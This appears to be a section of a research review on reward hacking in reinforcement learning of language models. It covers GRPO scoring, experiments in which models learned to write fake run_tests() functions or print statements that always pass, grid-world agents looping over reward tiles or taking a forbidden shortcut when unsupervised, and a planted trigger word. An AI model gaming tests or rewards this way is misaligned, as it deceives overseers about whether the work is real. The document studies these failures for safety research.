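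The answers still matter a great deal, because a model writes them piece by piece and what it has written so far shapes what it writes next. A model that opens with a fake test function then continues from different text than one that opens with a solution. In multi-step agent tasks, the model sees the result of each action before it acts again, so changing the reward changes the situations it faces as well as its answers.

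### Scoring an answer against its group

Most of the experiments in this section use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. This on-policy method has no critic, so it scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same prompt. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, give the score, or advantage, of each answer as:

advantage = (reward of the answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

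The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If every answer in a group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, as happened on some of Mendi and Bent's prompts. The exception is that some versions of GRPO also penalize drifting from the starting model, whatever the rewards are. So even if two runs use the same list of prompts, the reward function determines which of those prompts train the model.

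Suppose a programming answer earns 0.5 for usable code and another 3 for passing the tests, and the model writes 16 answers per prompt. A "hack" is an answer that fails the real tests but passes a fake test function the model wrote. The intended reward gives a hack 0.5, like any other wrong answer, while a reward with a loophole gives it 3.5, like a correct one. The table shows the advantages for four possible groups.

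| Answers in the group | Intended reward | Reward with the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 15 wrong, 1 hack | All 0 | Hack +3.87, wrong −0.26 |
| 13 wrong, 2 correct, 1 hack | Correct +2.65, others −0.38 | Correct and hack +2.08, wrong −0.48 |
| 15 hacks, 1 correct | Correct +3.87, hacks −0.26 | All 0 |
| 16 hacks | All 0 | All 0 |

When a problem is too hard for the model, it learns nothing from that problem under the intended reward, but a single hack strongly reinforces hacking under the reward with the loophole. Once hacking is common, the intended reward would strongly favour one correct answer among 15 hacks, while the reward with the loophole would give all 16 answers the same score, so the model would learn nothing from them. When all 16 answers are hacks, the model learns nothing under either reward, so correcting the reward at that stage would have no effect on that prompt.

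The size of the faulty reward matters little. If the hack in the first row earned 0.6 instead of 3.5, its advantage would still be 3.87, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

### Training with and without a loophole

*Steering RL Training*, a report on a project that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised, compares runs of this kind. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 256 answers per step in groups of 16. In the version with the loophole, the model could replace the function that checked its code by defining its own run_tests() in its answer.

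Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack only 0.09% of the time. At that rate, an attempt would appear about once every four steps. Until one succeeds, the two reward functions give the same scores to everything the model has written. In all the runs the researchers observed, the model discovered the loophole and was hacking within about 80 to 100 steps. When tested on new problems with the loophole open, the models trained with the loophole hacked about 79% of the time, and those trained without it about 0%. In another 14% of cases, the models trained with the loophole solved the problem but also wrote their own test function.

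Wu and Tang ran a similar comparison on two other small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They also measured how well the trained models could program, including on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard tests that the models had not trained on. They gave the models access to the test function when measuring hacking and took it away when measuring correct solutions, so a model could not raise its programming scores by hacking.

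| Model and training | Hacking (%) | LeetCode solved (%) | HumanEval solved (%) | MBPP solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, no loophole | 2.5 | 15.2 | 68.2 | 52.4 |
| Phi-4-mini, loophole | 99.9 | 1.2 | 57.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no loophole | 1.9 | 6.8 | 48.7 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, loophole | 78.9 | 1.9 | 43.2 | 40.2 |

The loophole clearly caused the hacking and also reduced the models' programming skill, but the total effect doesn't show how. The direct effect was that the reward didn't favor working code over a fake test. The loophole also had effects through the data. Once hacks filled the batches, the models had few genuine solutions to learn from, and groups made up entirely of high-scoring answers stopped contributing to training.

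Another result in *Steering RL Training* shows how hard it is to make the reward the only difference. In some runs with the loophole, the researchers subtracted 3 points from every hack, using a monitor that could check each answer against the real tests. A hack then earned 0.5, the same as any wrong answer in the runs without a loophole. The two sets of runs should therefore have given the same reward to the same answers, but the models trained with the penalty solved significantly more problems than those trained without the loophole.

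The prompts mentioned run_tests() only in the versions with the loophole, which might explain the gap. The researchers also had other suggestions, including that models without a loophole may make some attempts to interfere with the checking, which would be hard to detect. The same difference in prompts is a second difference between the runs in the main comparison, between 79% and 0%. It is unlikely to account for much of that gap, since the untrained model rarely hacked when it saw the sentence about run_tests().

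The researchers also made the monitor wrong 10% of the time. One of the three runs then learned to hack heavily, because hacks received a higher average reward than honest wrong answers. Nine hacks in ten received 0.5 and the tenth received 3.5, for an average of 0.8, while an honest wrong answer received 0.5. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average for hacks to −0.1. A small change in the penalty could therefore change whether GRPO favours hacks or honest wrong answers.

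The other two runs with the same settings avoided this outcome. Across their experiments, most runs either never hacked or hacked 40–60% of the time, and the researchers warn that a single run would often have led them to the wrong conclusion. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a later paper from the same project, adds a medical conversation task that partly rewards flattery and also lists variability between runs as a difficulty.

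### How much hacking varies when the reward stays the same

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) examines when hacking takes over, using 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode problems with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Every run used the same reward formula. The runs covered 33 *recipes*, which differed in factors such as the model, prompt order, learning rate and number of answers per prompt. The *onset* of hacking is the first step at which at least half the answers are hacks.

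Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach the onset of hacking sooner. Writing more answers per prompt tended to make the onset earlier, probably because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack. If 0.09% of answers are hacks, a group of 16 has about a 1.4% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has about a 5.6% chance. Putting the easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

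Runs of the same recipe also varied widely. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times on the larger model, split each ten at random into two sets of five, and used the median onset of one set to predict the median of the other. The table gives the average error over 100 such splits, along with the error of their simulator, SimHack.

| Recipe | Error of five real runs | Error of SimHack |
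|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order of prompts, first version | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| Random order of prompts, second version | 27.9% | 13.8% |
| Prompts most prone to hacking first | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| Prompts most prone to hacking last | 44.5% | 18.1% |
| Easy prompts first | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| 32 answers per prompt | 40.3% | 19.3% |
| 64 answers per prompt | 22.3% | 8.5% |

The error of zero probably arose because hacking rarely took over, not because it always began at the same step. Runs that never reached the onset received the last step of training as their score, so the medians would be identical if most runs never reached it. If so, a lower learning rate alone was enough to prevent widespread hacking within the training time. Someone who had corrected the reward and lowered the learning rate together could easily have credited the reward.

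On average, the median onset of hacking differed by 23.5% between two sets of five runs with the same reward. If hacking starts 20% later after a slight change to the reward, that is therefore very weak evidence that the change caused the delay, even with five runs for each reward.

SimHack predicts the onset for a recipe that nobody has run. It ignores the network's weights and keeps three probabilities for each prompt, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. A simulated run works like this:

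1. Estimate the starting probabilities from answers that the model writes before reinforcement learning.
2. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step and draw their answers at random from the current probabilities.
3. Score each answer against its group, as GRPO does.
4. Adjust the probabilities for every prompt, including prompts outside the batch, and return to step 2.

The adjustments act on the shift in each prompt's probabilities (measured on a logarithmic scale) since the start. Apart from a smoothing term, the rule is:

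new shift = (1 + η × m) × old shift + η × b

Here η is the learning rate, and m and b depend on the answers in the batch. The number m strengthens or weakens a tendency that training has already produced, and b adds a new push, for instance when rewarding a hack on one problem makes hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues estimated these effects from ten real runs of the smaller model and then simulated 100 runs of each recipe for the larger one.

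SimHack's average error was 11.3%, about half that of five real runs. It also ranked the recipes by onset better, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. Deng and colleagues then used it to choose four new prompt orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orders, although the reward was the same.

The simulator separates drawing answers from the update, so it could in principle run the crossed design from earlier sections with almost no extra computation, although Deng and colleagues didn't try this. They fitted the simulator to runs with one reward formula, so its predictions for another would need checking against real runs.

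Comparing paired runs too early can also mislead. Wu and Tang found the same three phases in all five seeds for both of their models. For roughly the first 10 steps, the models often tried to rewrite the tests but failed, because they wrote real checks that their own code could not pass. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that could never fail, and hacking became the dominant behavior. A comparison at step 20 could have suggested that the loophole was harmless.

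Wu and Tang thought the models went back to hacking because honest work earned too little reward, and tested this without changing the loophole. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did return to it. They also limited how many correct answers per step could count towards the update. Hacking returned sooner in both models as they lowered the limit from 50 to 10.

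What a model learned before reinforcement learning also affects how much it hacks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that first went through supervised training, in which it learned to reproduce example answers. Some of the examples contained hacks, and the model hacked heavily during later reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed those examples and ran identical reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout.

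The hacking apparently needed both the faulty reward and the examples, since nothing in GRPO would reinforce hacks that earn no extra reward. Retraining with only one of the two changed would make that one look like the cause.

### Agents that settle too early

In multi-step tasks, an early habit can also keep a model from ever seeing the situations that would correct it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to move around small grid worlds described in text. The model saw the new grid after each move, and GRPO compared whole episodes in groups of four. Before this training, the models scored poorly on both the reward they received and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. The gap between the two scores appeared later.

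In Boat Race, a simplified relative of the CoastRunners game, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest models scored about 22 on the training reward and about 0 on the hidden score.

The training reward was a proxy that did reward the loop, but Çağatan and Zhao roughly estimate that an agent completing laps would have earned about 50 on it. The models did badly even on their training reward because they never tried completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. In their account, the models could read the grid well enough to find a nearby reward at once, and GRPO reinforced collecting it before they had tried anything else.

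A corrected reward might not help in such a case. If it rewarded only complete laps and no episode in a group completed one, every episode would receive the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the group. Rewarding progress around the track would be more likely to help. The retraining test could give opposite results for these two rewards, though both reflect what the designers want.

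Çağatan and Zhao tried scoring individual steps more finely in two tasks, and it didn't break the habit in either one. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, and a bonus for varied output also failed to break it. In Absent Supervisor, a game that punishes a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present, the exploration prompt delayed the model's use of the shortcut but didn't prevent it.

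Island Navigation failed for a different reason. The models were trained on the intended reward, which favours reaching the goal without stepping into the water and subtracts a point for every step. The smaller models misread water tiles as goals, probably because both end the episode. Drowning quickly also lost fewer points than wandering around, so GRPO reinforced it. Because the reward was already the intended one, the retraining test has nothing to correct. The failure isn't goal misgeneralization in Langosco and colleagues' sense either, because the agents also did badly during training. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal, but some runs with other seeds did not.

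### Removing the answers that earned the reward

Another way to test a reward's influence is to remove the answers it favoured. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause to check whether a method found that cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". During GRPO, a random half of the answers were eligible for a bonus of 8 if they contained "QZXBT".

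Nautiyal then retrained the model without the answers that had received the bonus and tested it on 20 new prompts. The number of responses containing the word fell by seven, three and six out of 20 on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers at random had no measurable effect on any seed, which is good evidence that the boosted answers mattered.

The model began learning the behaviour before GRPO, in 200 steps of supervised training on ten examples that linked the two words. On the first seed, it still gave the planted response to about 65% of the prompts after Nautiyal had removed the boosted answers, so the bonus accounts for only the rest of the behaviour. These retraining runs also predate checks that Nautiyal added to catch faulty runs, and they used an earlier setup in which the bonus applied throughout training. In his main runs, the bonus applied only during the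 first 200 of 1,000 steps.

The main runs also varied a lot across the three seeds, ending with the word in 100%, 40% and 70% of responses under identical settings. That spread is larger than any of the three drops, so comparing a run with the bonus on one seed to a run without it on another could have given very different results depending on the seeds chosen.

Deleting an answer is a different change from correcting its reward, as with the records that Liu and colleagues removed. Under GRPO, a deleted answer leaves its group, while an answer that loses its bonus stays in the group, and training makes it less likely if its reward is now below the group's average. The size of the drop may therefore differ from what a corrected reward would achieve.

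Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Nautiyal also tested less intensive methods that try to identify the responsible answers from their gradients, the weight changes each answer would produce. The answers these methods selected were correct about four times as often as chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient size, without any information about the planted word, did as well or better on two of three seeds.

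This happens because, under GRPO's scoring, groups with equal rewards contribute nothing to the gradient. A step's gradient is therefore large when many of its groups have varied rewards, and the bonus caused that variation. The methods had mostly identified the steps in which the model was learning something, but not which answers had taught it the word. Nautiyal didn't test Liu and colleagues' formula, which has a separate sampling term.

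### Hacking after training on correct answers

All these cases involve rewards that a designer could correct. In 2025, another group produced more hacking from training data in which every outcome was right. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong. Only a solution with a special case for the wrong test could pass them all. In the system prompt, which precedes the request, they told the model to pass the tests even if that meant adding special cases. It did so in 28% of its answers.

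The researchers kept only honest answers. They sampled ten answers per problem to find ones without special cases, filtered the results with a language-model judge, and looked through many of them by hand. The final dataset had 146 examples. They then trained the model on these answers by supervised learning, in two versions:

- With the original system prompt, which encouraged hacking, the model hacked less after training than before.
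- With that prompt removed, the model hacked significantly more, on new problems of exactly the same kind.

The answers were the same in both versions, and none of them was a hack. In the reasoning before the code, however, half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. With the prompt removed, the model was learning to think about the tests without being told to, and this apparently affected it more than the code that didn't hack the tests.

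The starting model also made a difference. The same 146 answers increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, training without the original prompt led to more hacking than training with it. Because this effect also appeared in models that hadn't written the answers, the researchers concluded that hidden traits passing between copies of the same model could not be the whole cause.

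This experiment shows that correct outcomes don't guarantee good behaviour, and that seeing a model hack isn't enough to infer that its training rewarded hacking. If Ngo asked how many outcome labels one would have to correct, the answer would be none. But whether the labels were correct depends on what the designer wanted them to cover. They were perfect for the final code, but a designer who also cared about the reasoning could say that the selection rewarded the wrong thing, because it accepted answers that had considered cheating along the way.

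This experiment provides less evidence about reward functions in on-policy training, because the update used no reward and the model wrote no new answers as it learned. The answers came from a model instructed to hack, whereas GRPO normally uses the same prompt to generate answers and to train on them. The experiment changed the context, while Tang and colleagues' replay of preference data changed the order of the data. The researchers think the mechanism in this experiment is almost certainly not why leading models hack.

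*Steering RL Training* contains a closer on-policy parallel. In some runs, the researchers used the monitor that could check answers against the real tests to remove every hack from the update, and left the other rewards unchanged. Hacking rose slowly to 0.9%, although they had expected it to disappear, and attempts to overwrite the test function increased. An answer that solved the problem and also wrote its own test function was not a hack by their definition, so it stayed in the batch and earned full reward. With the penalty, which gave hacks a lower reward and left them in the batch, hacking stayed at about 0%.
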